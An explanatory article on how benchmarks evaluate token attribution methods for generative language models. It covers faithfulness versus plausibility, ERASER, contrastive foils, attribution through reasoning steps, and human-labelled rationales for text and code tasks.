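# Benchmarks for token attribution in generative language models

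## Token attribution and the two things a benchmark can test

Token attribution explains a language model's output by scoring how much each input token contributed to a chosen part of it. A language model is a neural network that continues a text, which it processes as tokens (words or parts of words). Developers use the scores to find where a false statement in a summary came from, or to pick the passages that an answer should cite. Many methods compute these scores, and they often rank the same tokens differently. Benchmarks compare the methods using a fixed set of inputs and a scoring rule. A benchmark can test whether the scores agree with what people consider important, or whether they reflect what the model's output depends on, and a method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

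The word "attribution" is also used in two other areas of research. In work on citation, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses it for whether an identified source supports a generated statement. Data attribution, for which *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, traces a model's output to examples in its training data.

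### How a model generates text, and what an attribution map records

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model picks one of these, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. In a decoder-only model, the kind this procedure usually involves, the computation at each position can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the generated tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step:

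$$P(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Each factor depends on the prompt and on everything the model generated before that step.

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit*, give a short illustration. Inseq is a software library that computes attribution scores for generative models. The prompt is "To innovate one should", and the model continues it with "think outside the box". Treating each word as one token, the four steps look like this:

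| Generated word | Model's probability for it | Score of "innovate" |
|---|---|---|
| think | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| outside | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| the | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| box | 0.99 | 0.15 |

At the first step, the target (the generated token being explained) is "think". The word "innovate" receives 0.70 of the score, and the other three prompt words share the remaining 0.30. These four numbers are the attribution map for "think". At the second step, "think" becomes the fifth input token and receives 0.47 of the score. When the target is "box", most of the score goes to "think outside the". The probabilities of the words in the idiom multiply to about 0.38, and nearly all of the uncertainty is in the first word.

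The words the model has already written, called the generated prefix, are both outputs and inputs, and they can receive a large share of the attribution score. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured this share on short answers to 120 factual questions, using one model and one attribution method. The attribution mass (the share of the total score that falls on a given set of tokens) was 29% for the generated prefix, 25% for the question, 10% for a system prompt, and 36% for the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a chat. Anyone who read those attribution maps as a ranking of the words in the question would therefore have been looking at only a quarter of the total score. Other models and longer answers may well divide the mass differently.

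Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) give a more formal definition in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They define an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input, a list of the pieces of that input to score, and the text the model generated, and returns one number per piece. The pieces may be single tokens or whole sentences. Each number should reflect the piece's influence, and a piece has influence if removing it would substantially change the probability that the model generates the same text. An attribution map is therefore a claim about the model that an experiment can contradict. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attribution is narrower than explanation, which also includes rules, similar examples and counterfactual cases, because attribution only divides a single prediction among the parts of its input.

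### The families of methods

Gradient methods calculate how fast the target's score would change under a very small change to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model. But this gradient can be close to zero where a larger change to the token would still alter the output, as Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) note in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. Integrated Gradients addresses part of this problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from an empty baseline, usually all zeros, to the real input. In principle, its scores then sum to the difference between the model's score for the target on the real input and on the baseline.

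Each layer of a transformer, the network design behind these language models, mixes information between positions according to attention weights. Attention rollout combines these weights, which the model computes anyway, from layer to layer to estimate how much of each input token reaches the target. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that attention-based methods attributed some models' answers accurately and others' very badly, so their own method learns how much to rely on each part of the attention mechanism.

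Perturbation methods mask, delete or replace tokens and run the model again. A token's score is the resulting fall in the target's probability. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) proposes a version that replaces a random 30% of the tokens in each round with substitutes from a second language model and then updates the scores.

Linear surrogate methods also run the model repeatedly. They remove a different random subset of the input each time and record the target's probability. They then fit a weighted sum that predicts this probability based on which tokens were present, and each token's weight is its score. LIME (2016) and the more recent ContextCite work in roughly this way.

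Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. A token's score is the average change in the prediction from adding that token to those already present, over all possible orders of adding the tokens. A prompt of four tokens has 16 subsets, and one of forty has over a trillion, so practical versions use only a sample.

Hidden-state matching scores a context token by how closely its internal representation, a list of numbers inside the network, resembles that of the answer token. Pramanik and colleagues, who are promoting a rival method, say that hidden-state matching performs well mainly where the answer copies the context word for word.

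These families define importance differently, so some disagreement between them is expected, but the extent is striking. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A user who has only one map cannot tell whether another method would have highlighted different tokens.

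### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. For an attribution map, this means how well it agrees with what they consider important. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its output.

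The word "box" in the example shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose that after "To innovate one should" is deleted, "think outside the" still leads to "box" with almost the same probability. A map that put nearly all its mass on "innovate" would then be unfaithful, though plausible, since that word carries the idea the idiom expresses. A map with its mass on "think outside the" would fit the experiment much better, but it may disappoint a reader who wanted to know why the model chose that idiom.

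Something close to this happened in a demonstration by Sarti and colleagues, who gave a small model a question together with passages from Wikipedia. The passages received low attribution scores, although a reader would expect them to account for the answer. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised the answer, and it still answered correctly when they repeated the question without the passages. This is good evidence that the model could answer from memory, but it doesn't quite prove that it did so when it had the passages.

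Human opinion is therefore a poor test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people already understood how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation. They make the same objection to human-supplied labels, which mark the tokens a benchmark treats as important. These labels record what a person would rely on to reach the right answer, but an explanation of a wrong answer should show what misled the model. Measuring whether explanations make users better at their work doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

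The usual alternative is a perturbation test, which removes, masks or keeps tokens according to their scores and measures how the output changes. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the highly scored tokens are removed, and a large change suggests that the output depended on them. Sufficiency is how well the output is preserved when only the highly scored tokens are kept. Both measures are necessary because a text can contain redundant evidence. If a review calls a film "dreadful" in one sentence and "awful" in another, either word alone may be enough for a "negative" verdict. A map that highlights only "dreadful" would show good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, since "awful" remains after "dreadful" is removed.

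One weakness of these tests is that they assume different parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg point out this assumption but do not endorse it. They also doubt that any method will ever be faithful without exception, because an explanation simplifies the thing it explains. They would rather measure how faithful a method is, so that it could count as faithful enough for one model and task but not for another.

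### ERASER, and why generated text is harder

ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) set the pattern for testing both qualities. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) built it for models that mostly choose from a short list of answers. It brings together seven datasets. In one, a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and in another, whether a clinical trial found that a treatment increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. For every dataset, people had marked the snippets of text that support the correct answer. These snippets are called rationales, which are subsets of the input offered as enough to explain or reproduce an output. ERASER scores a method for its agreement with the human rationales and, separately, for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It also reports how random scores perform.

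The early results show why the separation matters. On the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues applied several attribution methods to the same classifier, so any difference came from the methods alone:

| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Higher is better in both columns. Attention matched the words people had marked much more closely than LIME, which did hardly better than chance, but removing LIME's top words affected the classifier's predictions more. LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, though only slightly on the two with the longest documents. Attention was closer to people's choices on five datasets, and LIME led on both measures on the other two. The classifiers in this comparison are from an older generation, so the figures don't show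 which method suits a current model. Later work has kept the design. Zhao and Shan, for instance, evaluate attributions for generative models with adapted versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Adapting attribution from classifiers to generative models is complicated because a classifier gives one answer per input and needs one attribution map, while a generative model makes a separate prediction for each token it writes. A reply of 200 tokens therefore has 200 maps, each over a slightly longer input than the last. Someone has to decide which maps matter or how to combine them.

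Attributions for generative models are also harder to test because there is no fixed list of answers. When a tester deletes words from a film review, a classifier must still divide its probability between "positive" and "negative", so a shift from one to the other is easy to interpret. A generative model spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary. Zhao and Shan found that this made the probability of any one token highly sensitive, so the classifier versions of the measures needed changing. A generative model can also give much the same answer in different words. With part of its prompt missing, the model in the example might write "be creative" instead of "think outside the box". The probability of "think" would fall sharply, although the advice had barely changed.

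Human labels are harder to obtain too. ERASER could draw on existing datasets in which people had marked the evidence for a sentiment or a factual claim. Most generated text has no such labels, and for many tokens it is unclear what a label would mean. An annotator could mark the words that make a review negative, but would have little basis for deciding which words of "To innovate one should think outside" account for the next word, "the".

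## Deciding which attribution question the benchmark asks

An annotator can't label the important tokens for a generated word without knowing what the labels should explain. Nguyen gives the example of a model that is prompted with "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and writes "Le chien est noir." If the labels should cover everything that helped the model predict "noir", they include "Le chien est", because those words make a French adjective likely. If they should cover only the part of the prompt that accounts for the meaning of "noir", they include only "black". Both sets of labels are correct, but a method that matched one perfectly would score poorly against the other.

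### Five choices behind an attribution map

Nguyen argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst has made five choices, which together form an "Attribution Contract". Here they are for three questions about the translation:

| Choice | Next-token question | Prompt-only question | Whole-span question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Sum of the log-probabilities of all the French words |
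| Held fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Output explained | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Generation process | Left to right | Left to right | Left to right |
| Eligible tokens | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Prompt | Prompt |

The model score is the number that the method divides among the tokens. It may be the target's probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the logit, which is the raw score from which the model computes the probability. Tokens that the analyst holds fixed still affect the prediction, but the method never alters them or gives them an attribution score.

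In Nguyen's example, Integrated Gradients puts most of its mass on "Le chien est" for the next-token question. With those words held fixed, the mass moves to "black". The whole-span question covers all four French words, so "dog" should be labeled too, because it accounts for "chien". The word "French" in the prompt is a less obvious case. It probably matters a great deal for "Le" and much less for "noir", since the sentence is already in French by then. An annotator could reasonably mark it for the whole span but not for the last word.

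The attribution question depends on how the model generates text. Diffusion language models refine a whole sequence over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst can ask which words of the prompt explain the answer and which round determined it. A benchmark that labels only tokens can't evaluate answers to the second question.

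### The self-attribution fallacy

When a model summarises a document and adds a fact that isn't in it, an attribution method run on the false word may put most of the attribution mass on the preceding words of the summary and little on the document. The document may still have contributed to the error, for example through a misleading passage. A developer who concludes that it didn't commits what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, treating the answer to a next-token question as the answer to a question about the prompt. The developer may then adjust how the model generates text when the real problem is in the document. To learn about the document, the developer has to hold the summary so far fixed and score only the document's tokens.

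Nguyen's finding that 29% of the attribution mass fell on the model's own generated tokens, against 25% on the question, shows how easily this could happen. The model in that experiment was OLMoE-1B-7B, and the 120 questions came from Natural Questions Open, a public dataset. The model always chose its most probable next token and wrote at most 16. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each generated token, then changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens:

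| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generated prefix eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

An analyst can't turn a next-token map into a prompt-only map by deleting the prefix's scores, because the prompt tokens also change rank, as the comparison in the top row shows. With the prefix held fixed, Integrated Gradients no longer starts from a fully empty baseline, and it measures the prompt's effect with the complete prefix present throughout.

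The other comparisons are more surprising, since all three scores describe the same token. The reason lies in their gradients. Write z for a logit, p for a probability, t for the target and v for any token in the vocabulary:

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_t = p_t \, \nabla \log p_t$$

An input token can raise the target's log-probability by lowering the logits of competing tokens, even if the target's own logit doesn't change. The gradient of the target's probability, p_t, is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by p_t, so at a single point both gradients rank the input tokens the same way. But Integrated Gradients combines gradients from many points, and p_t varies between them, so the two rankings can differ. If a benchmark applies one method to logits and another to probabilities, some of their disagreement comes from the choice of output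 quantity and not from the methods.

Numerical error may also explain some of the reordering. The scores from Integrated Gradients should add up to the full change in output from the baseline, a property called completeness. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, whose router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As the input moves away from the baseline, the router switches sub-networks, and the output jumps in ways the gradients don't capture. On 60 of the questions, the median error was 56% of the true change with 20 integration steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen held the router's selections fixed as well, the error fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. An analyst may therefore have to state which tokens and which of the model's internal decisions are held fixed.

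A benchmark that required completeness would have rejected these maps, yet they did reasonably well in perturbation tests. Removing tokens in the order of their scores worked better than a random order for 91% of the targets, and restoring them in that order worked better for 78%. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with the margin over random, at -0.26 and -0.22. Beating a random order is easy, but the result suggests that completeness is a poor substitute for testing the ranking. Nguyen's rule for such tests is to alter only the eligible tokens and measure the same model score that the method explained. For a whole span, this means rescoring the original text rather than generating new text.

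### Why this word and not another

Even with these choices settled, asking why a model produced one word can cover several of the model's decisions. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary gradient map gives the highest score to "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". Yin and Neubig therefore compare the target with a foil, a word that the model could have produced instead. The important word is "dog" when the foil is "crying". If the foil is "walking", it is "stop", because people usually stop things they dislike.

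The calculation subtracts the foil's score from the target's. For a method that blanks out one token at a time, the contrastive score of token i is

$$S(x_i) = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

where q is the model's output for a word, y_t is the target, y_f is the foil, and x with the subscript ¬i is the input without token i. If blanking "from" lowers the outputs for "barking" and "crying" by 4 each, "from" scores 0. If blanking "dog" lowers them by 3 and 1, "dog" scores 2.

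The choice of foil determines which tokens a benchmark should label. In the translation, if the foil for "noir" is "blanc" (white), the label belongs on "black". If the foil is the feminine form "noire", the label belongs on "chien", a masculine noun that the model has already written. A benchmark that scored only prompt tokens might have no correct label for the second foil. Yin and Neubig found a similar effect in an English–French translation model. When they asked why it had translated "it" as "il" rather than "elle", the map highlighted the French words "nouveau vase" in the unfinished translation.

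Contrast also lets researchers produce labels by rule. BLiMP contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ slightly, and only one is acceptable. Yin and Neubig took 11 of these sets and used automatic parsing to find the word that decides between the two versions. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", with "herself" as the foil, that word is "teenagers". They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, the average of per-sentence scores that are 1 if a labelled word ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on.

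These are some of their results for GPT-2, using gradients multiplied by the token embeddings:

| Example, with the deciding word in italics | Average distance to the target | Random scores | Ordinary map | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "*Katherine* can't help herself" | 2.94 | 0.718 | 0.468 | 0.791 |
| "A *sketch* of lights doesn't appear" | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 |
| "Tracy praises *those* lucky guys" | 2.05 | 0.406 | 0.354 | 0.482 |
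| "Phillip was lifting *this* mouse" | 1.00 | 0.437 | 0.984 | 0.507 |
| "*Jeffrey* hasn't criticized Donald" | 1.13 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.889 |

The contrastive maps do better than the ordinary ones when the deciding word is some distance before the target, and worse when it comes immediately before. Ordinary maps often favour the last token, so they score almost perfectly when that token is the labelled one. Sentences like the one about Jeffrey are nearly useless as a test, because so little text comes before the verb that random scores reach 0.853. These weaknesses are in the test sets, so they would also affect models newer than GPT-2.

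Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, reused the rules but dropped two of the subject–verb sets, including the one with Jeffrey. Many of the sentences in those sets resemble "Many people have hidden away", where either "many" or "people" could signal a plural verb, but the rule labels only the noun. They added a set with distractor nouns whose number differs from the subject's, and another with sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to Evelyn", where the target is the final "Evelyn" and the label goes on the earlier one. Their own methods, which trace how much each input token adds to the difference between the two logits, matched the labels better than gradients or erasure did.

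Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human-supplied labels also applies to these rules, which describe what English grammar requires rather than what the model used. Ferrando and colleagues note that the models sometimes preferred the ungrammatical word.

Outside grammar, a suitable foil can be hard to find. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for foils in the failures of small Qwen3 models on four common benchmarks. Their target was the earliest token at which the output went wrong. Replacing the target with the foil had to correct the answer, and the model had to have scored the target clearly higher than the foil. They found such pairs for 17.0% of 300 failures on GAIA2 (tasks for AI agents), 19.6% of 270 on EvalPlus (programming), 20.8% of 265 on IFEval (following instructions) and 40.7% of 91 on MATH. A contrastive benchmark built to this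 standard would leave out most real errors. The position of the target was also somewhat uncertain. Four language models proposed it before people checked, and Tan and colleagues counted proposals within three tokens of each other as agreeing.

One of their examples shows that labels may also need a sign. The prompt forbids commas, but the smallest model writes a comma where "and" would have followed the rule. The word "commas" in the instruction should count against the target comma, so the word's correct score is negative. The score was clearly negative in a larger Qwen3 model but not in the smallest. A benchmark that expects every important token to have a high positive score would mark the larger model's map wrong.

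Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained. In one, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and wrote 0 instead of 1 after "1.4". Tan and colleagues think explaining this may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons. They also suggest comparing whole phrases or steps when an error builds up gradually, because no single token marks the point of failure.

### When the prompt acts through the reasoning

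Attribution is also more difficult when a model reasons before answering. If the prompt describes a purchase of apples and the model has already written "that leaves 12 apples", it can produce "The answer is 12" without using the prompt again. The numbers in the prompt determined the answer, but with the reasoning held fixed, they may have almost no effect on the last sentence.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to measure this indirect influence. Their framework, CAGE, applies an existing attribution method to every generated step, scoring both the prompt and the earlier steps. It replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the scores for each step sum to 1. These scores form a graph in which each link carries one piece of text's share of the influence on a later one. CAGE then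 passes each generated step's share back to the text that influenced that step, until all of it has reached the prompt.

Take an invented case with two prompt sentences, A and B, and two generated sentences. The first generated sentence depends 90% on A and 10% on B. The second depends 10% on A, 30% on B and 60% on the first generated sentence. The usual approach, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, discards the 60% and ranks B above A. CAGE gives A 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.64 and B 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.36, which reverses the ranking. If a matrix A holds the shares on all the links, the full calculation is

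$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is direct influence, the second is influence through one intermediate step, and so on. The sum ends because influence only runs from earlier text to later text.

Walker and Ewetz built their reference from arithmetic word problems of at least three sentences, inserting distractors (text meant to be irrelevant) between the sentences. They attributed the last sentence of the model's answer and counted every original sentence of the problem as important. Their coverage score is the proportion of original sentences whose share of the attribution is within 50% of an equal share. With four original sentences, an equal share is 25%, so each would need between 12.5% and 37.5% of the total.

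CAGE had higher coverage than row attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It had slightly lower coverage in the other three, all of which used Integrated Gradients. The average improvement was 40%. The largest was for ReAGent on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where coverage rose from 0.196 to 0.458. The highest coverage was 0.635, so more than a third of the original sentences received too much or too little attribution.

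The coverage score assumes that a model relies about equally on every original sentence, and nothing in the construction shows that it does. A faithful map that gave 60% of the credit to one decisive sentence would lose points. Passing credit through many steps may also spread it more evenly, which the score rewards even if the spread is inaccurate. CAGE also beat row attribution in all 120 comparisons using deletion tests, though some margins were tiny. This is stronger evidence because deletion tests don't depend on these labels.

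CAGE discards negative scores because Walker and Ewetz found that keeping them could make the totals explode or cancel out. But answering a contrastive question often requires negative scores, as the forbidden comma shows, so the two approaches don't combine easily.

### What the benchmark has to state

For the translation, a usable entry might specify the model's own output, the target "noir" with "blanc" as its foil, the difference between their logits as the score, the earlier French words held fixed, and the prompt tokens as eligible. The label is then "black". A benchmark needs to settle the following points for every item:

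- Which text it explains, and which part of that text. A set built from the question collections NarrativeQA and SciQ, for instance, uses the first token of the answer. If the labels belong to a reference answer and the model writes a different one, they no longer apply.
- Which model score the methods explain, and whether they all explain the same one.
- Which tokens can receive a score, including the formatting tokens. In Nguyen's experiment, leaving those out would raise the question's share from 25% to about 39% without any change in the model.
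- Whether generated text is eligible, held fixed, or a route through which credit returns to the prompt.
- Which foil the question assumes, if any, and whether a label marks evidence for the target, against it, or both.
- Whether one label is enough when two words carry the same information, as with "many people".
- Whether the scores apply to tokens or sentences, and how the benchmark converts one into the other. Walker and Ewetz average the token scores within each pair of sentences for the two methods that use Integrated Gradients, but for the perturbation methods they replace whole sentences, which can give a different result.

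## Collecting token importance labels from people

People can either mark the important words in a text before seeing any attribution map or judge finished maps. Researchers can use the marked words to score any method, including future ones. Judging maps takes less time per study but has to be repeated for each new method. In both cases, "Which words are important?" is too vague a question, because two careful people can reasonably answer it differently. The protocols below differ mainly in the question annotators answer instead.

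### Guessing a hidden word

In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) collected their own labels because they knew of no language-modelling dataset with human rationales. They define the best rationale for a model's prediction as the smallest set of context words from which the model would still predict the same word. They wanted human labels of the same kind, short but sufficient for a person to predict the word. They set up a guessing game for two volunteers rather than asking annotators to estimate how few words would be enough.

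The texts came from Lambada, a corpus of narrative passages. Its creators chose passages whose final word people can predict reliably only by using the wider context as well as the last few words, so the rationales are not trivial. Vafa and colleagues left out passages in which the final word had already appeared, since a person could simply pick it from the visible words. The game then works as follows:

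1. A selector reads the whole passage and ranks 15 different words by how much they would help someone guess the final word. The final word itself is not allowed, and the word just before it must come first.
2. A predictor, who sees only the top-ranked word and a blank at the end, guesses the final word.
3. The selector's other words appear one at a time, with gaps that suggest how much text is missing between them. The predictor guesses again after each one.
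4. The words visible when the predictor first gives the right word, or a synonym, form the human rationale. If the predictor never gets there, another person tries.

The sample screen for predictors shows the words "phone", "reception", "able" and "get a", followed by the blank. Most people would probably guess "signal".

Nobody tells the predictor whether a guess is right. If the game stopped at the correct answer, the predictor would learn from each new word that the last guess was wrong, and would change it for that reason alone. The fixed first word matches how GPT-2 works, since the model predicts from the position of the preceding token and needs that token to do so.

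The protocol doesn't guarantee the shortest possible rationale. If the selector ranks an unhelpful word third, that word enters every rationale of three words or more. A lucky guess can also end a rationale too early. The rationales for the 107 annotated passages average 6.0 words.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

A second set of annotators repeated the game for 15% of the passages, or about 16. To compare the results, Vafa and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

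$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the proportion of words on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the proportion expected if each had marked the same number of words at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose two people each mark 7 words in a text of 30 and have 5 of them in common. They also agree on the 21 words that neither marked, which makes 26 of the 30, or 87%. Random marking would produce about 64% agreement, because most words are unmarked. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.867 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642), or about 0.63.

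The average kappa for Lambada was also 0.63, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. Some of that agreement probably came from the rules, which put the same first word into every rationale. The figure is also rather uncertain because only about 16 passages were annotated twice.

### Greedy rationalization and the Lambada results

Finding the shortest sufficient rationale for a model requires testing every subset of the context, which is impossible for a passage of normal length. Greedy rationalization approximates the shortest rationale by adding one token at a time, each time choosing the remaining token that most increases the probability of the target. It stops when the target becomes the model's most probable next word.

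For instance, suppose the target is "bark" and the rationale so far contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" raises the probability of "bark" to 0.41, while adding "hungry" gives 0.13, "The" 0.04 and "and" 0.03. The algorithm keeps "loud" and continues if "bark" is still not the most probable word. On 40 other prompts where exhaustive search was feasible, greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones.

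GPT-2 was not trained to make predictions from text with most of its words missing. When its only input was the word "the", from any position except the start of a text, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version on text with random words removed. This took 15 hours on one GPU and didn't harm the model's predictions on complete text, but the results below are for the fine-tuned model.

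For the other methods, Vafa and colleagues added tokens in order of their attribution scores until the model predicted the target. They compared each rationale with the human one using F1, which combines precision (the share of the method's tokens that people also chose) and recall (the share of people's tokens that the method found):

| Method | Average rationale length in tokens | F1 against people |
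|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 17.9 | 0.35 |
| Attention, all layers | 48.7 | 0.28 |
| Attention, last layer | 54.6 | 0.25 |
| Gradient norms | 60.2 | 0.22 |
| Gradient × embedding | 68.3 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.8 | 0.21 |
| Attention rollout | 73.9 | 0.19 |

Greedy rationalization came closest to the human rationales, though an F1 of 0.35 is low. The other methods scored lower mainly because they needed so many tokens before the model predicted the target. If every method stops after five tokens, attention over all layers beats greedy rationalization, so the ranking depends on the stopping rule. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and these scores don't show which method would match people best on a current model. The annotations are still usable because they don't depend on any model.

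### Programmers marking task descriptions

The guessing game needs a target short enough to guess, and a whole program is too long. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, instead asked programmers to mark the words and phrases in each task description that they considered essential to solving the task. The labels cover 1,138 Python tasks, 164 from HumanEval and 974 from MBPP. Both benchmarks include tests that check whether a program works, so researchers can compare the attribution maps for correct and incorrect programs.

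Two of the researchers, each with more than five years of Python experience, did the marking. They began by reading the HumanEval tasks and their solutions, and then marked 20 descriptions independently, with a kappa of 0.68. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed on four kinds of important words:

- data types, such as "string" or "list"
- operators, such as "sort" or "compare"
- conditionals, such as the phrase after "if"
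- properties, such as "all", "first" or "closer"

Under these rules, kappa rose to 0.72 on the remaining HumanEval tasks and was 0.73 on MBPP. The two researchers resolved every disagreement by discussion. A third researcher, who had not taken part, marked all 164 HumanEval descriptions independently. Agreement among the three, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two annotators), was 0.64.

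The labelling took 192 person-hours, or about ten minutes per task, including training and discussion. The average description has 29.6 words, of which 7 are labelled. Properties make up 45.2% of the labels and data types only 2.6%.

Shared rules make labels more consistent, but they also limit in advance which kinds of words can be marked as important. A programmer who relied on an example in the description, or on a familiar function name, would have had no obvious way to record that. All three annotators also co-wrote the study. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of keywords is highly subjective and may not represent what a larger group of programmers would mark.

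### How the models compared with the programmers

Kou and colleagues computed attribution maps for six models using up to twelve methods. They then calculated F1 between the 5, 10 or 20 highest-scoring tokens in each map and the programmers' labels, giving partial credit for overlapping phrases.

The method they call BERT masking matched the labels best. It replaces each word with a substitute from BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, and asks the code model to write the program again. The word's score depends on how much the wording of the program changes. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, deletes tokens instead and had a budget of 50 altered inputs. These are some of the averages for the five open models:

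| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| Input × gradient | 38.3% | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| Attention, last layer | 30.9% | 47.2% | 51.4% |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| Attention, first layer | 26.9% | 43.4% | 50.5% |

The gradient and attention scores here are sums over the steps where the model wrote code. Summing over the steps where it read the description usually gave slightly lower agreement. The methods score almost the same on the top 20 tokens because 20 tokens cover most of a typical description, so nearly any map would include the labelled words. A cutoff close to the average number of labels is more informative.

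Kou and colleagues conclude that models and programmers consistently attend to different words, and that GPT-4 is the least like a programmer. The F1 scores for the top five tokens give only partial support to the claim about GPT-4:

| Model | Tasks solved | BERT masking | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 30.0% | 31.7% |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 23.7% | 47.1% | 30.0% |
| InCoder-1.3B | 15.2% | 44.3% | 30.9% |
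| GPT-J-6B | 11.6% | 45.2% | 30.3% |
| PolyCoder-2.7B | 5.6% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| CodeParrot-1.5B | 3.6% | 46.9% | 30.2% |

Under BERT masking, GPT-4's token scores match the programmers' labels less closely than any other model's, but under SHAP they match slightly more closely than any other's. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed their own way of reasoning. The attribution method could equally explain the low agreement under BERT masking, because that method gives a substituted word a high score even if the substitution is trivial and GPT-4 only rewrites a correct program in different words.

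Agreement with the labels also did not predict how many tasks a model solved. CodeParrot had the highest F1 for the top ten tokens, 60.8%, but solved the fewest tasks. Most of the open models' programs were wrong, and, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, labels for a correct solution are a poor check on token importance maps for wrong ones.

### What the wrong programs showed

Kou and colleagues also checked whether the maps could explain errors. CodeGen and GPT-4 together produced 920 incorrect programs, and two researchers examined a random sample of 211, using the maps from BERT masking. Simple cases took about five minutes each, and harder ones 10 to 15. The researchers judged that the map explained the error in 57 programs, or 27%:

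| Pattern | Programs |
|---|---|
| High score on the right word, but the wrong code for it | 25 |
| Low score on a descriptive word, such as "individual" | 13 |
| Low score on a data type or value | 7 |
| Low score on a condition | 6 |
| Low score on the operation, such as "count" | 6 |

In one case, the task was to write a function that matches an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen's program required at least one "b", and none of the words in "followed by zero or more" was among the highest-scoring tokens. In another, the task was to find the nth Bell number, which counts the ways to divide a set of n items into groups. "Bell" scored highly, but CodeGen wrote a program for factorials.

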